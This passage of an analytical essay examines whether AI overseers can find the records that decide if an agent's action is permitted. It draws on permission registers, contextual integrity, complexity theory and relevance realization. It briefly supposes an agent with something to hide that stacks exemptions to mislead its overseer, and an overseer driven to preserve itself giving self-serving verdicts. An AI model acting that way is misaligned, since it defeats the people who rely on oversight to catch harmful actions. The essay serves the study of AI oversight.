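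Both conclusions follow from what the overseer had read. McCarthy noted that circumscription gives the right answer only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. It works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, where everyone accepts that nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions, but it produces only a conjecture for someone who has to cross a real river.

The philosopher Richard Holton has suggested that moral principles contain a similar assumption. On his account, "lying is wrong" means that if an action is a lie "and that's it", the action is wrong. "And that's it" means that, given the facts, no other principle overrides this one. An overseer that has read R and E needs a similar clause before it can approve the email, and no single record can supply it.

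Like Fodor's claim about relevance, the qualification problem suggests that any record could matter, not that many do. McCarthy noticed that people think of the normal crossing first and usually never consider sea monsters, let alone estimate their probability. This works well if sea monsters are rare. Suppose a company sends 100 outside emails a day, and a record of an unexpected kind determines whether one in 10,000 of them is acceptable. An overseer that checked only the expected kinds would miss the deciding record about once every 100 days. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the email could do, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

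Some particularists also think that certain facts have a default significance. If pain is bad by default, only the cases where it isn't bad need a special explanation. An overseer can likewise start from the usual verdict and look for signs that a case is unusual. This saves a lot of work as long as unusual cases show such signs. The case of the sold email domain might not, if the address looks the same as before.

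### What users want and what others may know

What a user wants can depend on almost as many things as what is right does. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) note in *Contextual Agent Security* that whether an agent should delete an email can depend on what the email contains, whether the goal is to erase sensitive messages or clear out trash, and whether the account is for work. Users also want different things. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that blocks an agent from sending passport details to any site except recognized airlines. The rule would frustrate someone who books through a specialist travel service and be too loose for someone who never wants to share the details.

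For actions that pass on information, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity reduces the number of questions an overseer has to ask. On this theory, whether it is appropriate to share something depends on the norms of the setting. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow of information, and all five must fit those norms. The law-firm email might look like this:

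- **Data subject:** the company's business partner, whose terms are in the contract.
- **Sender:** the company, through its agent.
- **Recipient:** the law firm.
- **Information type:** a contract draft.
- **Transmission principle:** the terms on which the information passes, such as in confidence and for legal advice.

An overseer can manage five questions but also needs to know the norms, and the records that answer the questions could be anywhere in the store. In early work on computer versions of the theory, Barth and colleagues took norms from legislation and wrote them in formal logic, but most companies have many norms that nobody has written down. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the relevant norms are hard to identify in advance because an agent may turn one instruction into actions on several services, each with its own setting.

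Language models have had trouble with this kind of judgment. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models' judgments diverged from human norms as the contexts became richer. That is worrying for long jobs, which have very rich contexts, although the study's models are now old. The same group later gave models persistent memories of invented users. According to *IDP-Bench* (2026), the models often disclosed sensitive details inappropriately.

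In the tests in *Capable but Careless* (2026), an agent that withholds everything fails, because the task requires it to share some information and withhold the rest. An agent's judgment of what is appropriate to share can also drift. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to treat private information as shareable after seeing other agents disclose such information. If model overseers drift in the same way, a store full of past disclosures could make the next one look normal to them.

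### Closing the list by decision

The company in the law-firm case could avoid much of this by adopting a convention like the one for puzzles. It could keep a register of permissions and decide that the agent may email an outside address only if the register has a current entry for it. Someone adds an entry for the law firm on day 19 and deletes it on day 30. When the manager's request arrives on day 34, the overseer looks up the address, finds no entry and refuses. The overseer doesn't need to find R, E or V, and the lookup takes about the same effort whether the store holds a thousand records or a million.

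Refusal by default also changes what happens when a record is missed or missing. An overseer that searches the raw store and misses V approves an email it should have blocked. If an entry is missing from a register, the overseer refuses the email, and the manager can complain and have someone add the entry.

But the register helps only as long as it matches what the company wants, as some variations on the case show.

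| What happened | Verdict from the register | Verdict the company would want |
|---|---|---|
| Someone issued V and deleted the entry | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Someone issued V but forgot to delete the entry | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Nobody issued V, but the entry expired on day 33 | Forbidden | Permitted |
| The entry is current, but a stranger has bought the firm's email domain | Permitted | Forbidden |

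An expiry date would protect the company against the mistake in the second row. If the exemption had lasted only ten days, it would have ended on day 29, even if no one had deleted it. But expiry dates cause wrongful refusals like the one in the third row, so someone has to keep renewing permissions that are still needed.

The fourth row is harder to fix. The approval follows the rules, so an overseer that checks only authorization would correctly pass it, and the contract would still go to a stranger. The company could require the agent to confirm who owns a domain before sending anything there, which would address this danger but not others that nobody has anticipated.

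The judgment about relevance now falls to whoever writes the rules. On day 19, that person has to decide whether the exemption covers the whole firm or one address, and whether it includes signed contracts or only drafts. This is the rowboat problem again, but the rule writer faces it instead of the overseer. The rule writer has some advantages, since they know why they are granting the exemption and one decision can cover hundreds of emails. But they don't know what someone will want to send on day 34.

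Moral philosophers have debated a similar trade-off. Generalists say that adopting principles early protects people from special pleading, which here would mean a hurried manager deciding that this particular email is an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions research in other fields, much of which suggests that rules do better than expert judgment. Particularists worry that relying on rules makes people inflexible and leads them to force complicated situations into familiar categories. A register has both effects, because it gives a manager under pressure less room to argue, even when the manager is right.

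So the first premise is false for an overseer that only checks authorization against a closed list, but it remains plausible for one that also has to catch authorized actions that are harmful or unwanted.

### Permission rules in practice

Tsai and Bagdasarian tried to get the benefits of a closed list without having a person write it. In their system, Conseca, a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy for that task alone, and ordinary code checks each action against the policy. If Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the policy might allow only emails from Alice, to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. The model that writes the policy receives only information the developer trusts, such as usernames and folder names, so an attacker cannot change the policy by sending Alice an email.

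Tsai and Bagdasarian ran an agent five times on 20 office tasks under different policies. It completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. It completed none under a policy that blocked every change, because every task required it to write something. They also tested the agent with an email that asked it to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. They wrote the tasks themselves and call the results preliminary, but the tests show that a narrow policy can still let an agent do most of its work.

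Shielding the policy writer from untrusted text also limits the policies it can write. If the user says "do what my manager's email asks", the model can't determine which actions to allow, because it isn't allowed to read the email.

Yan studied rules that users write for themselves. 113 people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model had flagged. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

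The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided everything and 54% for the group with the model. This was mainly because people avoided firm rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, users had personally approved 133.

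Whether those approvals were mistakes depends on the standard. When the agent asked whether to phone the airport to confirm the flight, all 31 people whose rules led to the question said yes. The call was outside the task, but apparently they wanted it. Fifteen of 31 approved the public post about being away from home, which is harder to defend. The simulation was also short and had nothing real at stake, so people may have been more relaxed than they would be with their own money.

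Broad categories were part of the difficulty. A rule about spending would either allow or block both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass they hadn't. But broad categories can't fully explain the difficulty. Every action that involved private data was unrequested, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything the user had requested, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. They didn't know what the agent would ask for, so it made sense for them not to rule out these actions in advance.

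Someone also has to decide which actions a rule covers. Yan built a separate classifier that used a model to sort software tools into categories from their descriptions. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. An overseer with a perfect list of rules would still make errors like these when applying them.

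On a long job, asking the user whenever no rule applies defeats the purpose of having an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says of its coding agent that frequent requests for approval mean users "can't kick off a large task and walk away". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had turned off at least some requests, either by using the mode that skips permission checks or by clicking "don't ask again" for the tool that runs commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

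Yan suggests learning narrower rules from what users do. If someone keeps approving emails to the same recipient, the system could offer to allow that recipient from then on while still asking about new ones. This would reduce the questions without requiring anyone to foresee every case. The system would also need a good way to take permissions back. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, two of them only between sessions. Another two updated their rules from users' one-time decisions and gave users no way to undo the change. In such a system, the exemption from day 19 could become a standing rule, and the company could not put V into effect on day 30.

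## How hard it is to work out exactly what is relevant

The pessimist's second premise is that it takes too much work to determine exactly which records are relevant, because whether one record matters depends on the others. Computer scientists have studied almost the same problem to explain which parts of an input account for a program's verdict, such as turning down a loan or flagging a medical scan. They have shown that the shortest justification for a verdict can be extremely hard to find, though an overseer can often reach the verdict without it.

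### A second reason to refuse

Suppose that on day 33 the company also received a client's terms (record K), which forbid sending the draft to anyone outside the company. The email to the law firm is now forbidden if K holds, or if the ban (R) holds and the exemption (E) is not in force. Since V withdrew the exemption, the email is forbidden on both grounds.

To study such cases mathematically, we can treat the verdict as a yes-or-no function of the *d* records in the store. Each record has the value 1 if it is in the store and 0 if it is missing. With a small letter for the value of each record, the rule for the email is:

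forbidden = *k* ∨ (*r* ∧ (¬*e* ∨ *v*))

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". All four values are 1 in the actual store, so the email is forbidden.

An obvious way to test whether a record matters is to remove it and see whether the verdict changes. In this case, removing any one record does not change the verdict.

| Removed from the store | What still forbids the email | Verdict |
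|---|---|---|
| K | R, because V has cancelled E | Forbidden |
| R | K | Forbidden |
| E | K, and also R | Forbidden |
| V | K | Forbidden |
| K and V | Nothing, because E is in force again | Permitted |
| K and R | Nothing | Permitted |

An overseer that tested records by removing one at a time would conclude that none of the four matters. It would have to remove two at once to discover its mistake. In a store of 1,000 records, that means trying as many as 499,500 pairs instead of 1,000 single records. If there were three independent grounds for forbidding the email, removing pairs would change nothing, and the overseer would have to try sets of three. With four grounds, it would have to try sets of four, of which there are more than 41 billion.

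When there are several grounds for refusal, the overseer has to find only one to refuse correctly. This redundancy makes relevance hard to detect, but it also makes a wrong approval less likely.

### What "relevant" means

Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, use three definitions that are standard in this field. They write about the features of an input, but the definitions carry over to records:

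- **Sufficient reason:** a set of records that fixes the verdict, whatever happens to all the others, and that would no longer do so if you left out any member.
- **Relevant record:** a record that belongs to at least one sufficient reason.
- **Necessary record:** a record that belongs to every sufficient reason.

The email has two sufficient reasons, {K} and {R, V}, so K, R and V are all relevant but none is necessary. V has cancelled E, so E is not relevant, even though it is the record that would mislead an overseer that had not yet found V or K.

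These definitions depend only on the store, but whether a record is decisive also depends on what the overseer has read. An overseer that has read R and E needs one more record to get the verdict right. That record can be K or V, so the overseer doesn't need either one in particular.

The smallest sufficient reason is {K}. The other, {R, V}, is larger, but removing either member would make it insufficient. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) makes the same point with a rule of the same form, *x*₁ ∨ (*x*₂ ∧ *x*₃). An overseer could cite either set to justify a refusal. Finding some sufficient reason is often much easier than finding the smallest.

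A looser definition allows a small chance of error. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call a set of records *S* δ-relevant if keeping those records preserves the verdict with probability at least δ (delta) when the rest of the store is random:

*P*(Φ(*y*) = Φ(*x*) | *y* agrees with *x* on *S*) ≥ δ

Here Φ is the rule, *x* is the actual store and *y* is a random one. To produce *y*, you keep every record in *S* and toss a fair coin for each of the others to decide whether it stays. For the email, the probabilities are:

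| Records kept | Chance that the verdict is still "forbidden" |
|---|---|
| None | 68.75% |
| R | 87.5% |
| R and E | 75% |
| R and V | 100% |
| K | 100% |

Keeping E as well as R lowers the probability that the verdict is preserved. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, point out that keeping more can lower this probability in general, which makes small sets harder to find. Suppose an overseer wants a set that preserves the verdict with probability at least 80%. It starts with all four records and tries to drop K, V, E and R in that order. It can drop K, but not V, because R and E alone give only 75%. It then drops E and finds that it has to keep R. The result is {R, V}, although R alone would have been enough. The overseer missed the smaller set because it tried dropping V only while E was still in the set.

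### The hardness results

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources needed to solve them. The results about relevance involve five classes:

- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one.
- **PP** contains the problems for which a polynomial-time program that tosses coins says "yes" more than half the time exactly when the answer is yes, possibly by a minute margin.
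- **BPP** is like PP but with a comfortable margin, so that repeating the program a few times makes an error very unlikely.
- **NP^PP** contains the problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to problems in PP.

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a store has a δ-relevant set of at most *k* records is NP^PP-complete for any δ from ½ up to, but not including, 1. This means the problem is among the hardest in the class NP^PP. As far as anyone knows, such problems are much harder than those in NP, which already includes many that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time.

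Many sets of records might qualify, which accounts for the NP part of the difficulty. The PP part comes from checking even one set, because the overseer has to work out how many of the possible stores give the same verdict. If the overseer keeps 10 records out of 1,000, there are 2^990 ways to fill in the rest.

Sampling largely removes the second source. The overseer can generate random stores, apply the rule to each and count how often the verdict stays the same. This works unless the true probability is very close to δ, and an overseer rarely cares whether a set preserves the verdict 90% of the time or 89.99%. Suppose it only has to tell sets that reach δ from sets that fall at least 10 percentage points short. By the formula in the paper, 220 random stores are then enough to keep the chance of error below one in three, and 922 are enough to keep it below one in a hundred, however many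 records the store holds. Allowing this margin lowers the problem's complexity from NP^PP to NP^BPP.

The overseer still has to choose among the possible sets, and settling for a set of roughly the right size does not help. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to estimate the minimum size within a factor of *d*^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1, unless P = NP. Reporting the whole store every time already achieves a factor of *d*. If *d* is 1,000 and α is 0.1, the factor in the theorem is about 500, so the guarantee it rules out is a very weak one. (The theorem is about what happens as *d* grows, so it does not prove that any particular store of 1,000 records is hard.)

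The proof hides a logic puzzle in the rule. The puzzle is a formula made of "and", "or" and "not", and solving it means finding values for its variables that make it true. This is a famous NP-complete problem called satisfiability, or SAT. In terms of the email, the construction comes to roughly this:

1. The rule forbids the email if the records present solve the puzzle, or if every record on a separate, very long list is present.
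2. In the actual store, every record is present. The long list is therefore complete, and the email is forbidden whether or not the puzzle has a solution.
3. If the puzzle has a solution, the fairly small set of records that spells it out is almost enough to fix the verdict. (The construction includes several copies of each variable to make this work when the other records are random.)
4. If the puzzle has no solution, only the long list can fix the verdict, and any set that does so must contain nearly all of it.

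An algorithm that could distinguish a fairly small minimum from a huge one could therefore determine whether the puzzle has a solution. Even a crude estimate of the minimum would be enough, because the list can be much longer than the puzzle.

The condition "unless P = NP" remains because mathematicians have not settled whether P and NP differ, though most expect they do. In June, the complexity theory blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) predicted that no proof would appear in its author's lifetime. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. A few days later, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still treated P versus NP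 as open.

### Rules that make relevance easier to find

These results cover every rule that someone could write with "and", "or" and "not". Some questions about relevance are easy for all such rules, and others become easy when the rule has a simple form.

Necessity is the easiest to work out. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that a record is necessary exactly when changing that record alone can change the verdict. Removing one record at a time is therefore the right test for necessity, although it was the wrong test for relevance. For a store of 1,000 records, the test requires applying the rule 1,000 more times. This works for any yes-or-no rule that is easy to apply, even a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

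Relevance is easy if the rule is a decision tree, a flowchart of questions whose branches never rejoin. A tree for the email could ask these questions:

1. Is K in the store? If so, the email is forbidden.
2. If not, is R there? If not, the email is permitted.
3. If R is there, is E? If not, the email is forbidden.
4. If E is there, is V? If so, the email is forbidden. If not, it is permitted.

Only two routes through this tree end in "permitted". The first requires K and R to be missing, so keeping either one blocks it. The second requires K and V to be missing, so keeping either one blocks it. A sufficient reason has to block both routes with no unnecessary members, so the only sufficient reasons are {K} and {R, V}. Keeping E blocks neither route, so E is irrelevant.

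Capdevielle and Cifuentes's algorithm does the same for a tree of any size. For each route to the opposite verdict, it lists the records that would block that route. It then discards any list that contains all of another list. Every record still on a list is relevant. Its running time grows at most in proportion to the number of records times the square of the tree's size.

A short rule can require an enormous decision tree. A rule that forbids an action if both records in any of 30 separate pairs are present would fit on a page, but its decision tree needs more than a billion endpoints. Letting branches rejoin makes the diagram far smaller, but Capdevielle and Cifuentes note that deciding relevance is NP-complete for these diagrams, even if no question appears twice on any path.

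Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) summarizes earlier proofs that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, even for decision trees. For neural networks, the problem belongs to a complexity class above NP. For linear models, it takes only polynomial time. In a linear model, each record adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the action is forbidden above some total. The overseer can then start with the records that count most towards the verdict and stop when the remaining records could no longer change it. Permissions rarely work like this, because the effect of an exemption depends on whether someone has withdrawn it.

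In the table below, "easy" means that a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means that none does unless P = NP.

| Task | Decision tree | Any rule that is easy to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the verdict from the whole store | Easy | Easy |
| Decide whether a record is necessary | Easy | Easy |
| Decide whether a record is relevant | Easy | Hard |
| Find one sufficient reason | Easy | Hard |
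| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Hard |
| Find the smallest δ-relevant set, with δ below 1 | Hard | Hard |

The task in the last row remains hard even for trees when a small chance of error is allowed. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds a smallest δ-relevant set, or even one with no spare members. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) extends the result about estimating the minimum size to trees. The 2022 paper also identifies an exception for trees in which each part shares few features with the rest. A company's rules might well have this structure if its email rules and payment rules depend on mostly different records.

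### When the records are only evidence

Many records in a store are clues that make a verdict more or less likely without settling it. One way to reason about such clues is with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show which facts affect the probabilities of others. In *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, Kwisthout (2022) defines an unobserved fact as irrelevant to the most probable explanation of the evidence if that explanation would stay the same whatever the fact turned out to be.

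Two facts can each be irrelevant by this test but relevant together. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the manager's request refers to the new version of the contract or the old one. With the numbers from Kwisthout's example, the probability that it is the new one starts at about 36%. One unread message would raise it to 42% and another to 44%, so neither alone would change the overseer's best guess that it is the old one, but together they would raise it to 60%. Similarly, removing either record K or record V changed nothing, but removing both reversed the verdict.

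Deciding whether a whole set of facts is irrelevant is hard. Kwisthout proved that a yes-or-no version of the problem is complete for co-NP^PP, the counterpart of NP^PP in which a computer checks proposed proofs of "no" instead of "yes". His algorithm tries every combination of values for the facts and works out the best explanation for each. That takes 1,024 rounds for ten yes-or-no facts and more than a billion for thirty.

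The problem becomes manageable if there are few facts whose relevance is in doubt, few facts to explain and few values that each fact can take. The network must also either be close to a simple branching shape or contain few other unobserved facts. Testing the relevance of one fact, or a small set, is feasible whenever finding the best explanation is feasible. Kwisthout thinks this may be enough for typical decision-support systems. Such a test would help an overseer that already suspects a particular record, but the pessimist's argument concerns an overseer that doesn't know which record to suspect.

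### Reaching the verdict without finding the smallest set

The second premise is therefore right about one task, finding the smallest set of records that justifies a verdict, which can take more work than any computer could do. But the pessimist needs to show that reaching the verdict takes too much work, and none of these theorems establishes that.

To judge the email, an overseer can read the store once in date order, noting R, E, V and K, then apply the rule and refuse. A store of 1,000 records takes 1,000 readings. The overseer doesn't need to work out that E was irrelevant or that K would have been enough by itself.

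This is true even of the hard cases in Wäldchen and colleagues' proof. Those stores contain every record on the long list, so an overseer that reads them all can see at once that the action is forbidden. It would have to solve the puzzle only if it were also asked for the smallest set of records that justifies the verdict.

In *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables*, Kwisthout and Schroeder (2024) tested whether a computer could find the best explanation faster by first sorting the unobserved variables into relevant and irrelevant ones. On Andes, a network of 223 variables for modeling students, the exact method took 0.16 seconds without sorting, while sorting first took 188 seconds. On Barley, a network about growing malting barley, the exact method took 1.5 seconds without sorting, while sorting first took about 40 minutes.

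Even when Kwisthout and Schroeder worked out beforehand which variables were relevant, the computer took about as long as the exact method on all four networks they tested, and its answers were less accurate. They suspect this was partly because their software did not take full advantage of the smaller problem. They also kept the number of variables to explain small, which favored the exact method. Still, the experiment gives a real example in which working out what was relevant took over 1,000 times as long as using everything.

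### When reading everything fails

An overseer can't always avoid the problem by reading the whole store, most obviously because there may be too much to read. If the agent adds one record with each action and the overseer rereads the store every time, 1,000 actions require reading 500,500 records. That growth is polynomial, but the total may still be more than the company will pay for. The store may also be too large for a model's context window, so the model would have to read it in parts and rely on notes about the earlier parts.

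If the overseer reads only some of the records, it needs a good way to choose them. In a store with no index or other organization, any record it skips could be the one that changes the verdict. In the original case, without K, an overseer that read a random 900 of 1,000 records would miss V one time in ten, and it would have to read all 1,000 to be certain of finding V.

Some rules are also hard to apply even after the overseer has read everything. Suppose the agent may accept a new order only if the company can still meet every deadline it has already agreed to. Checking this one-sentence rule means finding out whether a workable schedule exists, and many scheduling problems are NP-hard. Rules that depend on the best explanation of uncertain evidence can be as hard to check, because finding that explanation is NP^PP-hard in general.

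Other verdicts may not follow from any rule that people can state. The formal results assume that the rule Φ exists and that the overseer can apply it to any store. This assumption is reasonable for a register of permissions, but much less so for judging whether an authorized email would be harmful. In such cases, an overseer that reads everything has the evidence but still has to judge how the records bear on one another.

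Finally, a person may have to approve the action and may have time to read only a few records. A model that has read the whole store then needs to give a short justification with its verdict, though not necessarily the shortest one. For the manager, {R, V} would work as well as {K}, and including E would hardly matter.

*Additive Models Explained* (2025) treats finding a smallest sufficient reason and checking whether a given set is sufficient as separate problems. A reviewer who receives a short justification only has to check it. Checking can be hard when the rule is complicated, but it is easy for the email because the ban applies whenever its only exemption has been withdrawn, whatever else is in the store.

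### Hard cases and ordinary ones

Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their result is a "worst-case analysis" and does not make the task impossible in practice. People regularly solve problems that are NP-hard in general. In a companion paper, the same group describes a heuristic that found small relevant sets for image classifiers better than widely used methods did. The theorem means that any method that always works quickly must exploit some restriction on the rules. Real rules may well be restricted enough for such a method, since few companies would write a permission policy that contains a hard logic problem.

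The definition of a δ-relevant set also fits an agent's store rather badly, because it assumes that each of the other records is missing with probability one half, independently of the rest. Real records come in related groups. An exemption normally exists because there was a ban, and a withdrawal because there was an exemption. An overseer that knows this can rule out most of the random stores in the calculation and guess what to look for next.

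There is some evidence that few facts matter in ordinary cases. In one run that Kwisthout and Schroeder examined closely, on a network for monitoring patients, 4 of the 13 unobserved variables were relevant. On another network, Andes, the proportion was very low. But experts chose which variables to include in these networks, whereas an agent's store collects whatever turns up during the job.

Evidence about ordinary cases is also less reassuring if someone is trying to mislead the overseer. An attacker, or an agent with something to hide, could add exemptions that refer to other exemptions until the rules resembled a puzzle. The company could respond by refusing any action whose justification is too complicated to check, though this would also block some legitimate actions.

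## Relevance realization and the claim that relevance cannot be computed

A company can simplify its rules until relevance is easy to work out, but some cognitive scientists and biologists think no program could truly judge relevance, however simple the rules or fast the machine. If they are right, the pessimist's third premise holds in its strongest form, because no shortcut that a computer could run would find the decisive records. Their argument grew out of research on relevance realization, the process by which a living agent comes to treat some features of its world as mattering.

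### How an agent adjusts what it attends to

*Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards, 2012) describes explaining how agents find what is relevant as a problem throughout cognitive science. Vervaeke and his colleagues wanted a theory of this process rather than a theory of what is relevant, because relevant things have no property in common. A smell of smoke, a date on an invoice and a friend's silence can each matter in one situation and not in another.

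Proponents of relevance realization compare relevance to biological fitness. No trait makes an organism fit in every environment, so biologists can't draw up a list of fit traits. But Darwin could explain how organisms come to fit their environments through variation and selection. A theory of relevance could likewise describe how an agent keeps improving its choice of what to attend to.

The proposed mechanism is opponent processing, in which strategies with opposite strengths compete for the agent's limited resources. The most general opposition is between efficiency, which saves effort on the task at hand, and resilience, which keeps the agent able to cope with surprises. Narrower oppositions include exploiting what already works versus exploring alternatives, and focusing on one thing versus spreading attention over many. The agent keeps checking which strategy is working and shifts its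 effort accordingly, rather than settling on a fixed balance.

An overseer could work this way too. One process would follow the records that mention the law firm and quickly find the ban (R) and the exemption (E). An opposing process would spend some time on records that mention nothing familiar, and might find the withdrawal (V). The overseer would give the second process more time if it often found records that changed the verdict, and less time if it found nothing for weeks.

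A program could do all of that. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the 2012 account treats relevance realization as an algorithm that runs repeatedly. Vervaeke co-wrote both papers, so the claim that relevance cannot be computed is a later addition to the theory.

### The argument against algorithms

By "algorithm", Jaeger and colleagues mean any procedure that a general-purpose computer could carry out, which includes neural networks. Their argument has five steps:

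1. **Organisms live in a large world.** Nobody can list in advance the features that might matter to them. Even the same water poses different problems to a paramecium, which has to drill through it like syrup, and to a porpoise, which glides.
2. **Algorithms live in a small world.** Someone has already fixed what counts as data, which operations are possible and what the goal is.
3. **Heuristics cannot bridge the gap.** Before an agent can use a rule of thumb, it must recognize what kind of problem it faces and which cues bear on it. That is already a judgment of relevance, so the explanation is circular.
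4. **Relevance requires goals of one's own.** Things matter to an organism because they help or hinder its goals, and its first goal is to stay alive by continually rebuilding itself. An algorithm's goals come from outside.
5. **So relevance realization is not a computation.** Turning a vague situation into a well-defined problem has to happen before any algorithm can start.

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the distinction between large and small worlds in 1954. The third step resembles Dreyfus's regress of contexts, but Dreyfus argued against rules about facts, while the third step also covers heuristics shaped by evolution or learning.

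*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) applies the argument to language models. Jaeger writes that a model stays inside a world defined by its data and instructions, however much training data it has. In a later podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger*, he still presents judgment as something people do that "is not computational in nature", and relevance realization as a basic difference between living things and AI.

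### Incomplete does not mean unreliable

Jaeger and colleagues claim only that relevance realization is "not completely formalizable". They allow that a program could imitate it, but say the program would always miss some part of it, which they call a "semantic residue".

They liken this to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove some true statements. This is an analogy, not a proof. Computers still prove many theorems despite Gödel's limits, which suggests that a limit on computing relevance may also matter little in practice. The argument doesn't show whether an overseer would face this limit in one email in ten or one in ten million.

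Being alive does not make an organism reliable either. A bacterium swims towards sugar because that usually kept its ancestors fed, but Jaeger and colleagues point out that the trail does not always lead to food and that the bacterium may meet new dangers. They don't expect organisms to choose perfectly, only well enough to get by. It would be unfair to hold a machine overseer to a stricter standard and then conclude that only living things can do the job.

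A stronger argument for pessimism is that a program's errors, like those of Dennett's scripts, might cluster in situations its designers never imagined, and these situations could be the most dangerous. This is a reason to test overseers on unfamiliar cases, but it does not show that they will fail.

Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks, though he would call this mimicry. The neurobiologist Gilestro objects to this kind of argument in general. He describes a "mimicry trap", in which people admit that a performance would normally count as evidence of intelligence but dismiss it as imitation because of who or what produced it. One of his examples is the eighteenth-century reception of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved Black poet. The dispute matters a great deal for what we should think about machine minds, but much less for the law-firm email, because the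 company only needs the overseer to find V before the draft goes out, whether or not it does so by imitation.

### Whether a store is a small world

Jaeger describes a small world as one made entirely of explicit and well-defined data. An agent's store looks like a small world because it is finite and every record in it is a string of characters.

The records are explicit and finite, but not all of them are well defined. A register of permissions comes close, because an address either has a current entry or it doesn't. But to understand "The arrangement from the 19th has ended," the overseer needs information from outside the text about which arrangement people at the company meant and whether "ended" covers drafts they had already promised to send.

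The email takes effect in that outside world. If a stranger has bought the law firm's old domain, that matters even if no record mentions it. So a complete search of the store can still miss the fact that makes the email harmful.

Jaeger and colleagues also say that in a small world "there is no problem of relevance", which is hard to accept as it stands. Once the rule for the email is fixed, R and V are relevant in a precise sense and an unrelated lunch order is not, and the complexity results show that working out what is relevant can be extremely hard. A small world does lack the earlier problem of deciding which rule and which facts to write down. Whoever writes the company's rules has already made many of those decisions for authorization, but not for unexpected harm.

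### Where heuristics come from

The circularity objection would be decisive if each agent had to invent its own heuristics from nothing, but Jaeger and colleagues explain how bacteria avoid this. Trial and error over many generations left bacteria able to tell good substances from bad, so each bacterium inherits a working judgment of relevance and doesn't have to reason its way to one.

Training a neural network is also a long process of trial and error, so it might break the circle in a similar way. Jaeger and colleagues would reply that somebody else chooses what the network's training rewards, whereas a bacterium's test is whether it survives. If that is the difference, the objection to heuristics depends on the fourth step, that relevance requires goals of one's own.

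They also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that no program can fully capture a system whose parts all produce one another, as the parts of a cell do. His claim is contested, and a 2009 paper by Mossio, Longo and Stewart, which they cite, offers "a computable expression" of that kind of organization. Even if Rosen was right about cells, an overseer doesn't need to simulate a cell to work out whether V withdrew E.

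### Judging relevance to someone else's goals

The fourth step may be true of organisms, but an overseer's goals are supposed to come from outside it. The company wants to know whether the email meets the company's standards. A lawyer can find the documents relevant to a client's case without sharing the client's wish to win it. An overseer with a strong drive to preserve itself might be worse at the job, because it would have a reason to give whatever verdict kept it running.

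*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats values as filters that determine which parts of an overwhelmingly complex world deserve attention, and argues that any intelligence in the real world, biological or not, needs such a filter. If so, the filter could work on values that somebody else supplied.

The instructions people give an overseer will be incomplete, though. A company might tell its overseer to enforce the email rules but forget to mention that it also wants to keep its clients. An employee who cares about the company might notice a threat to a client relationship that no instruction mentions. The company could tell a machine to "prevent harm to the company", but the machine would then have to work out what that means in each new case, which is the large-world problem again.

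Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, put relevance to a supplied task to the test. They took two ideas from relevance realization, that relevance depends on the task and that it changes as an agent learns more, and built them into a system called R3CON. It answers questions about large collections of documents in four stages:

1. A language model reads each document and writes a note on what it contributes to the question.
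2. The model reads each document again, together with the notes on all the others. It doesn't see its own earlier note on that document, which may have missed something.
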